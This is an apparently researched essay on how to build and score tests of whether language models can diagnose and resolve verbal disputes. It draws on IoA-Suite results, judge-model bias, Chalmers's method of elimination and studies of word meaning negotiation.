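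This kind of error is common in related tasks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, used 449 documents that each contain one sentence at odds with the rest. GPT-4o, now an old model, raised an alarm on 76.3% of them, but it quoted the right sentence in only 70.3% of those alarms. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of documents in which it both noticed the problem and found it:

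0.763 × 0.703 ≈ 0.54

GPT-4o also raised an alarm on 39.9% of the documents that had no contradiction, so some of its correct alarms were probably luck.

A model that gets better at detecting errors does not always get much better at locating them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first error in step-by-step solutions. Giving them the answer cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they placed the error too late rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Correct detections rose by 22 percentage points, and correct locations by only about 12. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) describes a detector of false statements in medical text that had the second-best average F1 for detection but located errors no better than chance.

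### What counts as the right term

The strictest rule accepts only the exact phrase "best student". A program can apply this rule, but it would reject answers such as "best" or "top student". To allow for these, the designer can list acceptable synonyms in advance or use a measure of similarity. Tan and colleagues treat two sentences as the same if they score at least 0.8 on a measure based on shared words. That works for a long sentence that a model has copied with small changes. It would work badly for short phrases, because "top pupil" shares no words with "best student", while "worst student" shares one.

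A model that only has to name the responsible term can also guess it easily, since the teachers talk about little except who is the best student. To make guessing less reliable, every dialogue could include a second phrase that might be responsible, such as "the term's marks". In half of the verbal disputes, the teachers would mean different things by "best student", and in the other half they would differ over whether "the term's marks" include coursework. A model that always chose "best student" would then be right only half the time.

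The designer can record the results in a table that compares the phrase at fault with the phrase the model blamed. *Solver to System* (2026) does this for scientific simulations, after corrupting one of several representations of the same system. When the fault was in the code, the mathematics or the written description, models wrongly blamed the simulated trajectories more often than any other uncorrupted representation. Newer Qwen models were better at locating the fault once they had noticed an inconsistency, but they raised no fewer false alarms, which is a good reason to report fault location and false alarms separately.

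A more demanding rule requires the model to state both meanings and say who holds which. Here the answer would be that the first teacher judges by the highest average and the second by the most As. This is a much better test of whether the model has understood the dispute, but the answer key should not require more than the dialogue supports. If the second teacher says only that Betty has written three brilliant papers, he might mean the student with the most As or the one with the highest single mark. Answering "the highest single mark" is then not a mistake unless another line rules it out.

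A program can check the tested model's stated meanings without a judge model if the tested model also predicts which student each teacher would name in several new classes. A model that swaps the two teachers' meanings will answer wrongly for every class where the definitions apply to different students.

Sometimes more than one word is responsible for a dispute. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes questions with several unclear parts, where clarifying one part also settles another. If the teachers used "best" and "strongest" interchangeably, but each teacher meant something different by them, the answer key should accept either word.

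### How IoA-Suite scores an answer

Liu and colleagues have the tested model write multiple-choice questions that might reveal a hidden difference, rather than asking it to name the term. The model first reads the conversation and the speakers' public profiles. In the Torch example, one question could be which version the engineer should study, with Lua-Torch and PyTorch as options. Gemini 3 Flash then answers each question as each participant in turn, given that person's private brief and inner thoughts but not the other person's. A question reveals a divergence if the two answers differ, so no model has to judge whether the participants disagree.

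GPT-5.4 then judges the questions. It rejects a question if the answers differ only because of the wording, if the speakers had already shown the difference openly, or if an earlier question covered the same point. It tries to match each remaining question to one of the planted differences.

Suppose a dialogue has four planted differences and the model writes six questions. Two match two of the planted differences. One reveals a real difference that nobody planted, and three fail, perhaps because both participants gave the same answer. Liu and colleagues leave out the unplanted difference, so the scores are:

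Precision = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40

Recall = 2 / 4 = 0.50

F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 0.44

F1 would fall to 0.40 if the excluded question counted as an error and rise to 0.50 if it counted as correct. The choice matters less in practice, because GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 5.8 questions per dialogue, of which only 0.36 revealed an unplanted difference.

This method requires the model to put the two meanings into separate options, not just name a phrase. But the model does not have to say who holds which meaning, because the simulated participants supply that. A test for verbal disputes could use the same questions and also ask the model to predict each teacher's answer.

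### Results on IoA-Suite

Liu and colleagues tested nine models in two ways. When they asked the models to list hidden disagreements, F1 ranged from 22% to 34%. When the models wrote questions instead, every model scored higher, and F1 ranged from 28% to 50%. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | F1, listing disagreements | F1, writing questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% |
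| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% |

Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to write better questions. It first learned to imitate GPT-5.4 questions that had passed the judge's checks, then practised on 1,200 training dialogues with its F1 as the reward. This raised its test score from 28.0% to 51.8%, while imitation alone reached at most 38.1% and practice alone 31.3%. The trained model's 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, but matching a much larger model is still a large improvement.

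### Why looking for ambiguous words does worse

A simpler approach is to find the most ambiguous words in a conversation and ask what each person means by them. Liu and colleagues tried two versions. The first used WordNet, a database of English word senses, to pick the four phrases with the most senses. With GPT-5.4 writing the questions, F1 was only 2.2%. The number of senses a word has in a dictionary does little to predict whether two people use it differently. In the teachers' conversation, this method might choose "class" or "mark", which have many senses that nobody would confuse in a school.

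The second version asked the model itself to choose the four expressions most likely to have more than one interpretation.

| Model | F1, four most ambiguous expressions | F1, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9% | 43.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini chose the planted phrases about equally often, with overlaps of 43.8% and 50.0%. Most of the gap between the two models came from the answer options. GPT-5.4 tended to list general senses of a phrase, and both participants' meanings then fell under the same one. This is like asking the teachers whether "best student" means the strongest academically, the best behaved or the most popular. Both would choose the first option, so the question would not reveal how their meanings differ.

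Liu and colleagues conclude that a model has to spot ambiguous expressions and also work out how each person understands the conversation. The results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B fit this. But Gemini lost only about 3 points, so starting from ambiguous phrases may still work if the model then writes options that separate the two people's meanings.

### Which differences models find

F1 combines all six kinds of hidden difference, but only the definitional kind always concerns the meaning of a word. The next table gives the recall for each kind and its share of the planted differences.

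| Kind | Share | GPT-5.4 | Trained 8B model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 24.2% | 61.5% | 49.1% | 41.2% | 25.8% |
| Referential | 15.8% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| Criterial | 23.3% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 43.9% | 24.3% |
| Scopal | 18.2% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 26.1% |
| Presuppositional | 4.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 17.2% |
| Procedural | 13.3% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 40.6% | 23.8% |

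GPT-5.4 found 61.5% of the definitional differences and the trained model found only 49.1%, although the trained model had a slightly higher overall F1. Training raised recall least for definitional and referential differences, by 23 and 21 points, and most for criterial ones, by 41. F1 alone would therefore mislead someone choosing a model to diagnose verbal disputes. However, GPT-5.4 had more chances to find each difference, because it wrote 5.8 questions per dialogue and the trained model wrote 4.5.

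Referential differences, in which two people have different things in mind, were the hardest kind for all four models. The figures for presuppositional differences are less reliable than the others because they come from so few cases.

### Is the difficulty missing information or poor reasoning?

In a further experiment to find out why the scores were so low, Liu and colleagues gave three models some or all of the private material normally hidden from them.

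| What the model saw | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and public profiles | 49.5% | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus inner thoughts | 74.1% | 75.4% | 50.9% |
| The same, plus private briefs | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.8% |
| The same, plus both | 84.4% | 82.1% | 76.4% |

Even the small Qwen3-8B did far better with the briefs than GPT-5.4 did without them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked information, and that more careful reasoning about the conversation would not be enough.

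The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the briefs and thoughts often state what each person means. A model that reads them can compare two descriptions instead of inferring two meanings from a conversation. This would raise its score whether it had been missing information or had failed to use the information it had.

The trained model's results suggest that reasoning matters too. It was given only the conversation and public profiles, yet it closed about half the gap between Qwen3-8B's ordinary score and Qwen3-8B's score with all the private material. It found 451 planted differences that the untrained model had missed. In 206 of these cases, the untrained model had never asked about the phrase, and in the other 245 it had asked about the right phrase but had not written a question that worked. Some of the improvement may come from learning what sort of difference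 GPT-5.4 tends to invent, since the same process produced the training and test dialogues. Even so, the untrained model was clearly not using all the information available to it.

Some planted differences may be impossible to work out from the text. For example, the two colleagues at the investment firm who agreed about "clear economic gains" also agree to run an "internal pilot". Nina means a simulated portfolio, while Daniel means an account that invests the firm's own money. Liu and colleagues say the transcript gives no evidence either way. That may be slightly too strong, since Daniel calls the pilot an "incubation effort rather than just another backtest summary", which could hint at real investment. But it would be unreasonable to expect a reader to identify both meanings from that remark.

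*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar limit in mathematics. In 67.1% of the failed solutions, every equation was true, often because the model had carried out the wrong plan correctly. A checker that looked for signs of error within the solution flagged 12% of the wrong plans and 18.3% of the correct solutions. A different kind of check might still find such errors, according to the paper.

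In IoA-Suite, the shortage of evidence is partly deliberate. The instructions forbid the speakers to explain what they mean, and the judge rejects questions about differences already visible in the conversation. The test therefore leaves out many cases in which a careful reader could work out the difference from the text. A test of verbal disputes would need to include such cases, because the teachers' reasons are supposed to reveal their definitions.

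More information does not always solve the problem either. When Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6-terra the definitions from a set of contracts, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got wrong 83 questions it had previously answered correctly. Faulty questions may explain some of this. A designer also cannot rely on a model to show doubt when it lacks a definition. On redefined common words, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

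A designer could find out which dialogues readers can solve by showing people each one with two pairs of definitions, the real pair and a plausible alternative. For the teachers, the alternative might be "highest average" and "most improved". If readers cannot tell which pair is real, the dialogue does not contain enough evidence. Suppose readers could not tell in 30 of 100 dialogues, and a model gave the right meanings in 60 dialogues, all among the other 70. Its recall would be 60% overall but 86% on the dialogues that readers could solve, and the second figure would better measure its reasoning.

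### Errors by simulators and judge models

An IoA-Suite score also depends on the models that play the participants and judge the questions. The simulated participants are at least stable. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the questions and answer options, the participants still agreed or still differed, as before, on about 93% of questions, and F1 changed by no more than 1.4 points.

Stable answers may still differ from the ones people would give. The simulator is given each person's unstated assumptions in writing, whereas a real engineer might never have considered which version of Torch the lead meant until a question mentioned both. Comparisons in other settings have found large differences between simulated and real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found the simulated users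 more uniform and more cooperative. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that testing with simulated users underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Liu and colleagues, however, also tried their method in real meetings.

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned to write questions that happen to divide that particular simulator.

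The judge's decisions are harder to trust. In another of the published examples, a product manager and a data scientist agree to reduce "redundant output". The product manager means several reports of the same story, and the data scientist means repeated links in a network of data. GPT-5.4 asked what should be reduced, and they gave different answers. The judge matched the question to the planted difference but rejected it, on the grounds that the data scientist's remarks had already made the difference visible. Yet it accepted the trained model's question about the same difference in the same conversation.

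A difference's visibility in a conversation doesn't depend on which model asks about it. Yet in the two published examples, the judge made opposite decisions about three planted differences, each time in the trained model's favour. If it had accepted GPT-5.4's questions about them, GPT-5.4's F1 would have risen from 0 to about 0.31 in the first example and from 0.25 to 0.50 in the second, where it would have matched the trained model's score. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, and Liu and colleagues report no human check of the judge's decisions on the test set. Decisions about visibility do have a noticeable effect on scores, though. The judge rejected 149 of the trained model's 1,336 questions because the difference was already visible, and accepting them all would have raised the model's precision from about 50% to as much as 61%.

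Even a judge that applies its rules consistently can distort the scores. Suppose it decides whether a model has correctly stated what both teachers mean. If it accepts a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, and the model's true accuracy is *t*, then on average

measured score = a × t + b × (1 − t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. A model that is right 50% of the time would then score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge flatters weak models, penalises strong ones and makes the gap between them look smaller. Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

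t = (measured score − b) / (a − b)

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to grade a sample of the same answers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out.

The designer may need separate estimates for each tested model, because judges can favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where models ranked answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. A detailed marking scheme may not prevent it either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges given such a scheme still favoured models from their own family.

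GPT-5.4 wrote the IoA-Suite dialogues, was tested on them and judged the answers, so this kind of bias could have raised its score. In the published examples, however, it judged its own questions more strictly than the trained model's. In the teachers' dispute, a designer can avoid most of the problem by having a program check the model's predictions about new classes and using a judge only for explanations that a program cannot score.

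## Measuring whether the proposed fix ends the dispute

A model can name the right word, state both meanings and still give useless advice. If it told the two teachers to agree on who really counts as the best student, they would keep arguing about that. To test a fix, a designer must check what happens when the parties adopt it. Chalmers's work on resolving verbal disputes offers a standard for a good fix, although he wrote it for philosophers and not for marking models' answers.

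### The method of elimination

The obvious way to resolve a verbal dispute is to distinguish the senses of the word, as James did with "going round". But people often can't say what they mean by a word. Chalmers gives the example of Ishmael in *Moby Dick*, who insists against the naturalist Linnaeus that a whale is a fish. The two could agree that whales resemble fish on the surface and mammals inside, even if neither has a clear definition of "fish". Chalmers therefore recommends the method of elimination, which does not require definitions. For a dispute over a sentence S that may depend on a term T, it has three steps:

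1. Bar the term T.
2. Using the remaining words, look for a sentence S′ that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute is not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, with one exception described below.

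Roughly, the disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S if settling S′ either way would settle S the same way. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they will struggle to find any disagreement about Pluto that remains once they stop using the word "planet".

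The two parties might still disagree about what the president of the astronomical society said. If both accept the president as the authority on the word "planet", resolving that disagreement would end their dispute, but only because it would settle what the word means. Chalmers does not count disagreements of this kind.

If S′ contains another doubtful word, the parties can bar that one too and start again. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it, gives similar advice. In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they stop using "sound", Albert says that the fall produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experience, and these claims do not conflict.

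The two writers differ over how many words to bar. For free will, *Taboo Your Words* recommends also avoiding "choose", "decide", "responsible" and their synonyms. Chalmers allows "moral responsibility" at first, because that is what some philosophers really disagree about, and bars it later if it seems to be causing trouble. Barring more words makes it harder for a verbal dispute to reappear in different terms, but it can make a real disagreement harder to express.

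### The subscript gambit

When each party has offered a definition, Chalmers suggests the subscript gambit, a special case of the method. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. They stop using "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. Then they look for any disagreement about either ability.

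They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, or whether freedom₁ is what people truly value. In that case their dispute was substantive, and they now have a clearer question to discuss. But suppose they agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and brings a weaker kind of moral responsibility, that freedom₂ would be really valuable, and on everything else of this sort. Chalmers takes such agreement as a sign that the dispute was merely verbal.

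Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the barred one, and the gambit introduces two. The new words are harmless as long as each stands for a description that both people understand. In another essay, *Disputing Definitions*, he suggests much the same thing, saying that Albert and Barry could call their two meanings of "sound" an "alberzle" and a "bargulum". A test should require the descriptions as well as the labels, because a model that only recommended talking about "sound₁" and "sound₂" would not have told Albert and Barry what either label meant.

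### When there are no other words for the issue

Chalmers calls the exception to the method vocabulary exhaustion. He imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers barred that word, they could no longer state a disagreement about who is tall, even though the disagreement could still be real.

Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about which acts are right. If they stop using the word "right", they can still disagree about what people ought to do. If they also stop using "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree about everything they can still express, yet still disagree about whether an act is right. Chalmers thinks it would be a mistake to call this dispute verbal. He calls it a bedrock dispute, meaning a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms.

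Chalmers thinks such disputes are rare and suggests "ought", "conscious" and "exist" as words that can produce them. "Car" is not such a word, because two people who agree on everything else about a vehicle can only be disagreeing about what "car" means. Philosophers disagree about which words belong on the list. Chalmers includes "conscious", while Daniel Dennett argues that no real question about consciousness remains once we have settled questions about functions such as discrimination and verbal report. A designer who wants an uncontroversial answer key should avoid these words.

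### Turning the method into a score

Nobody appears to have scored fixes for planted verbal disputes. A designer could do it with four checks, which are a proposal based on Chalmers's method:

- **Meanings:** does the fix state both meanings correctly and say who holds which?
- **Restatement:** does it restate the question without the divergent term or a synonym?
- **Convergence:** when the dialogue runs again with the fix, do the parties' answers converge?
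- **Control:** in the matched substantive dispute, does the model's advice leave the real disagreement standing?

For the first check, the model can again predict how each party would judge new cases. An alarm clock ringing in an empty house makes a sound on Albert's definition but not on Barry's. Ringing in someone's ears with no outside source is a sound on Barry's definition but not on Albert's. For the second check, a program can search the restated question for the barred word and a list of synonyms, but a person should also look for synonyms the list leaves out.

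For the third check, the designer adds the fix to the conversation as a message from a mediator, and the models playing the parties continue with their original briefs. The designer should then privately ask each model to answer the restated questions and say whether any disagreement remains. The dispute is over only if their answers match and both say that no disagreement remains. Repeating the original question would be misleading, because even after a good fix Albert may still say that the tree made a sound and Barry that it didn't, because each uses "sound" in his own sense.

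Since models that argue with each other often end up agreeing anyway, some runs should use a message of similar length that only asks the parties to reconsider. Let V be the share of verbal disputes that end and C the share of control disputes that end. Then

effect of the fix = (V with fix − V with plain message) − (C with fix − C with plain message)

Suppose the plain message ends 50% of the verbal disputes and 50% of the controls, while the model's fixes end 85% and 55%. The effect is (85 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 30 percentage points. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12 to 48 points. A model whose fixes ended 85% of both kinds of dispute would score zero, because it would only be making the parties more agreeable.

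### Good and bad fixes for one dispute

Suppose an oak fell in a forest. Albert says it made a sound, and Barry says it didn't. Both know that it fell and that no person or animal was close enough to hear it. In the control case, both use "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, but Barry thinks the oak is still standing. A real test would need a less famous example, but this one shows how the checks work. The last two columns of the table are predictions.

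| Proposed fix | Meanings right? | Word gone? | Verbal dispute ends? | Control dispute survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert means vibrations in the air and Barry means somebody's hearing them, so ask about each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model notices the disputed fact |
| The dictionary defines a sound as a pressure wave, so Albert is right | No | No | Only if Barry defers to the dictionary | Yes |
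| Albert means vibrations in the ground and Barry means vibrations in the air, so ask about each | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sound is a noise, so ask whether the oak made a noise | No | Only in name | No | Yes |
| You mean different things by "sound", so you are both right | No | No | Often | Often not |

Using a dictionary to settle the dispute leaves out what Barry means, and it may not produce a winner. In *Disputing Definitions*, Albert finds a Merriam-Webster entry that defines sound as pressure waves, and Barry finds another that defines it as a sensation. Yudkowsky points out that dictionary editors record how people use words and have no authority to decide how people should use them.

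Sometimes, though, people do need a ruling, as the teachers would if they had only one prize to award. Chalmers notes that a court may have to settle what a word means before it can decide whether somebody broke the law. A bet may also need a definition. *What do you mean by negotiation?* (Noble, Viloria and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an online exchange in which one person offers to bet that the footballer Lionel Messi has fewer than five long-range goals, and another replies that it would be better to define "long range" first. The designer should therefore specify in the briefs whether anything depends on the word itself.

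Matching answers are not enough to show that a dispute is over. The ground-and-air fix relies on a distinction that neither man makes, yet both would give the same answers to its restated questions, since both believe that the ground and the air vibrated. But if Barry meant vibrations in the air, he would have to agree that the oak made a sound, and he denies it. In a wholly verbal dispute between people who know the facts, a correct account of the meanings should make each person's claim true in his own sense.

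"Noise" fails because Albert and Barry disagree about that word in the same way. The mistake is harder to spot in philosophy. A model might define free will as "real control over one's choices". This seems to help, but one side may take "control" to mean doing what one wants, while the other takes it to mean being the ultimate source of one's choices.

The last fix in the table happens to be true of the verbal dispute, but a model could give the same reply to any argument. In the control case, Albert and Barry disagree about whether a tree has fallen, and one of them is wrong. That reply might persuade them to stop arguing, when it would be better to go and look at the oak.

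### Evidence from teams of AI agents

The closest evidence that fixes help comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who pointed out hidden differences to teams of AI agents. All the agents were copies of the small model Qwen3-8B. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of hard programming tasks, two agents wrote code together. On HiddenBench, each agent held only some of the facts needed for a decision. After the agents had talked, another model wrote questions for them, as in IoA-Suite, and they discussed the task further if their answers differed. In a comparison condition, the agents only reconsidered whether any disagreements remained.

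| Condition | BigCodeBench-Hard | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion only | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents reconsider | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Questions from Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Questions from GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Questions from the trained 8B model | 25.0% | 35.4% |

Extra discussion alone does not seem to explain the improvement. On HiddenBench, questions from the untrained and trained 8B models each led to further discussion in 89.2% of cases, and added an average of 1.57 and 1.74 rounds respectively. But the trained model's questions raised the score by 10.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the untrained model's. Asking the agents to reconsider led to even more discussion but barely improved their scores.

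BigCodeBench-Hard has only 148 tasks and HiddenBench only 65, so the best gains amount to five and seven more tasks solved, and either could be partly luck. But the trained model's questions also raised the scores of teams made up of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B or of GPT-5.4, by 2.7 to 7.6 points on the two benchmarks. Scores rose in all six comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance.

This is still only indirect evidence about repairing definitions. HiddenBench gives the agents different facts by design, so the questions may have helped by prompting them to share what they knew. The researchers did not measure how many of the differences in either benchmark concerned the meaning of a word, and even in IoA-Suite only about a quarter do. The questions only exposed a difference and left the agents to work out what to do about it. The agents were scored on whether they produced correct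 code or a correct decision, which they can fail to do even when they understand each other perfectly.

A more direct experiment would build the mismatch into the task. The designer could ask two agents to write a program that counts a website's "active users", telling one that these are people who logged in this month and the other that they are people who bought something. The designer could then compare the effect of stating both definitions with that of simply asking the agents to reconsider.

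### How people repair meanings

People sometimes resolve a difference in meaning by discussing the word itself, which linguists call word meaning negotiation. *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2025) describes three parts: a trigger, which is the word that causes trouble; an indicator, such as "What do you mean by that?"; and the negotiation itself. The paper uses NeWMe, a collection of examples from phone calls, other spoken English and a Reddit debating forum. NeWMe contains 404 negotiations and 203 cases in which somebody raised a problem with a word but nobody took it up, so about a third of the attempts to start a negotiation failed. The collection was built by searching for set phrases, so the true proportion could be different, but a model that only asks what somebody means by a word cannot count on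 a useful reply.

*Not Just Semantics* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2024) lists definitions, examples and contrasts with other words as ways people explain themselves when they do respond. NeWMe, the project that studies these conversations, adds appeals to dictionaries. A scoring scheme should therefore accept more than formal definitions. For example, it should accept "Albert would count an alarm in an empty house, but Barry wouldn't", which explains the difference between them well.

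Some negotiations over a word's meaning are short. In one of Larsson and Myrendal's examples, someone asks a person who claims to be anti-sexist what "sexism" means, and the person replies that it means treating people differently because of their gender. *The NeWMe Corpus* notes that disagreements about what a word should mean can turn into extended debates. How common each kind of negotiation is depends on the setting. In a preliminary analysis of 2,857 passages from spoken British English, Larsson and Myrendal found 121 negotiations that arose because somebody had not understood a word and only 6 that arose from disagreement about one. In online debates, disagreements are more common, according to Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues in *Le corpus NeWMe*.

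The online arguments show why a fix that works on Albert and Barry may not work on people with something at stake. Larsson and Myrendal describe a Swedish forum where people argued about whether piercing a young child's ears is "child abuse". Some defined abuse as causing a child unnecessary pain that the child has not asked for, which supported their view of piercing. If everyone stopped saying "abuse", they would probably still disagree about whether parents may cause that pain, and a good fix would leave them with that question.

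A fix that removes the disputed word can also remove part of what people care about. *Word Meaning Negotiation in Online Discussion Forum Communication* (Myrendal, 2015) analyses an argument about a blogger who wrote that her nanny had "escaped" during a family trip to the United States. One person objected that prisoners and dogs escape, while employees quit. Another defended the word because the blogger had vouched for the nanny's visa. Both could have agreed that the nanny left without notice, but that description omits the suggestion that the blogger had a right to keep her. The fix would have to state that suggestion separately so that the two could discuss it.

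Models playing Albert and Barry have no such stakes, so they may accept a distinction more readily than people would. A high convergence score in a simulated dispute is therefore weak evidence that the same fix would satisfy two people.

### How well models revise definitions

If a fix fails because one party rejects the stated meaning, the model has to revise that meaning. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a similar skill in *The Counterexample Game*. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model looked for a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition to handle it, and they repeated the process. One counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying himself but is still playing a game.

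In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the definitions and judged whether the counterexamples were valid. Accuracy improved modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Better definitions have fewer flaws to find, which could explain some of the fall, but accuracy was no longer improving.

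The models had instructions not to just list exceptions, but the longer definitions increasingly read like lists. Showing the models the earlier rounds did not help. In separate ten-round runs with Opus 4.5 in every role, some conditions kept disappearing and coming back. The requirement that an expert understand principles, and not only know facts, did so about four times per run.

Opus was also a much more lenient judge than people were. Five raters, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, checked 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had produced. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. A rater and Opus disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those Opus was the one that accepted the counterexample. In one case that four of the five raters rejected, Opus argued that children's make-believe is a game partly because developmental psychologists and game theorists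 classify it that way. The raters often disagreed with each other too. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Newer models may do better, and Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game for comparison. The task also differs from repairing a verbal dispute. A definition of "game" has to fit everything people ordinarily call a game, whereas a fix for Albert and Barry only has to capture what those two mean by "sound". The private briefs specify both meanings, so the designer does not need a judge model with good intuitions about the word.

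The results suggest limiting how often a model can revise a fix. A designer could score the first version and up to two revisions, and report each version's length and effect on the dispute. A 95-word definition of "sound" might cover every case that Albert and Barry raised but be too long for either of them to use.

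## How constructed cases differ from real philosophical disputes

The teachers' dispute is easy to mark because the designer settles everything about it in advance. Each teacher has one definition, keeps to it, and has no reason to go on arguing once someone points out the difference. Disputes about free will or consciousness are rarely this simple. A designer can make constructed cases more like these disputes in some respects but not in others. The additions described here are all proposals.

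### Definitions nobody has written down

Each teacher's brief contains a definition, but a real speaker may not have one, as in Chalmers's example of Ishmael and the word "fish". Others have a definition that misdescribes how they use the word. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) imagines two such people discussing "bachelor". One believes he uses it for all men, and the other believes she uses it for all unmarried people. But when they consider particular people, both apply it only to unmarried men.

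| Person | By his definition | By her definition | What both say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married man | Bachelor | Not a bachelor | Not a bachelor |
| Unmarried woman | Not a bachelor | Bachelor | Not a bachelor |
| Unmarried man | Bachelor | Bachelor | Bachelor |

By comparing cases like these, the two can discover that both definitions were wrong. For Cohnitz, the meaning that matters is the one people actually attach to a word, even if they think they attach a different one. A model that compared only the stated definitions would wrongly report a mismatch in meaning here.

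A defender of planted cases can reply that a written definition is just a convenient way to make a character use a word consistently. Chalmers assumes that speakers have beliefs, often tacit, about what their words mean. Cohnitz thinks this assumes too much, because young children use words competently before they can think about what words mean. He looks instead at how a person would classify cases after ideal reflection, which is close to asking each teacher to name the best student in new classes. On either view, two people without written definitions can differ in the same way as two characters with briefs, but the difference is harder to find because neither person can state it accurately.

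Designers can imitate this well. A brief could give the character examples instead of a definition, plus a mistaken definition to offer if asked. The two people discussing "bachelor" would also make a good control case, because without it a model could do well by reporting a mismatch whenever two definitions differ.

The characters should be people who would keep their usage after thinking about it. Bob, who called Sue's honest mistake a lie, would change his mind on reflection. Chalmers still counts Bob's dispute with Ann as verbal, but on Cohnitz's account the two probably mean the same thing by "lie", since they would agree after reflection.

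### When one speaker is wrong about the word

Giving a character in a brief a private definition of a common word doesn't change what the word means in English. Cohnitz quotes an example from Balcerak Jackson's *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (2014). Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native German speaker, replies that there are far fewer. He has confused "billion" with the German "Billion", which means a million million, so he thinks Fozzy's figure is a thousand times larger than it is.

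Both men intend to speak ordinary American English. Guido defers to the wider community on what the word means, but he is mistaken about that meaning. He has therefore denied something true about the number 7 × 10⁹, even though he has no false belief about the world's population. Unlike the squirrel dispute, this one has no reading on which both sides speak the truth.

Names can cause the same trouble. In another of Balcerak Jackson's examples, Rolf has just seen a film with Burt Lancaster and Kirk Douglas. He says that Douglas was menacing, but he is picturing Lancaster. Scooter, who knows the actors, disagrees. The name "Kirk Douglas" refers to Douglas no matter who Rolf has in mind, so Rolf has said something false about Douglas.

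Someone could object that Fozzy and Guido's dispute is simply about population and that Guido has lost the dispute. Chalmers would still call it verbal in his broad sense, since they disagree about the number of people only because they disagree about the word. If an opponent refuses to call such disputes verbal, Chalmers offers to call them "schmerbal", because nothing important depends on the label. Knoll notes that many philosophers would treat the "billion" case as a paradigm of a merely verbal dispute.

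For a test, how to resolve a dispute matters more than what to call it. James could tell the campers that each side was right in its own sense, but Guido needs to learn what "billion" means in English, so a model that told Fozzy and Guido they were both right would be giving bad advice. A designer could write two versions of each item, one in which the character means whatever other English speakers mean by the word and one in which he knowingly uses it in his own way. The dialogue would have to show which he intends. In the first version, for instance, Guido could offer to look the word up.

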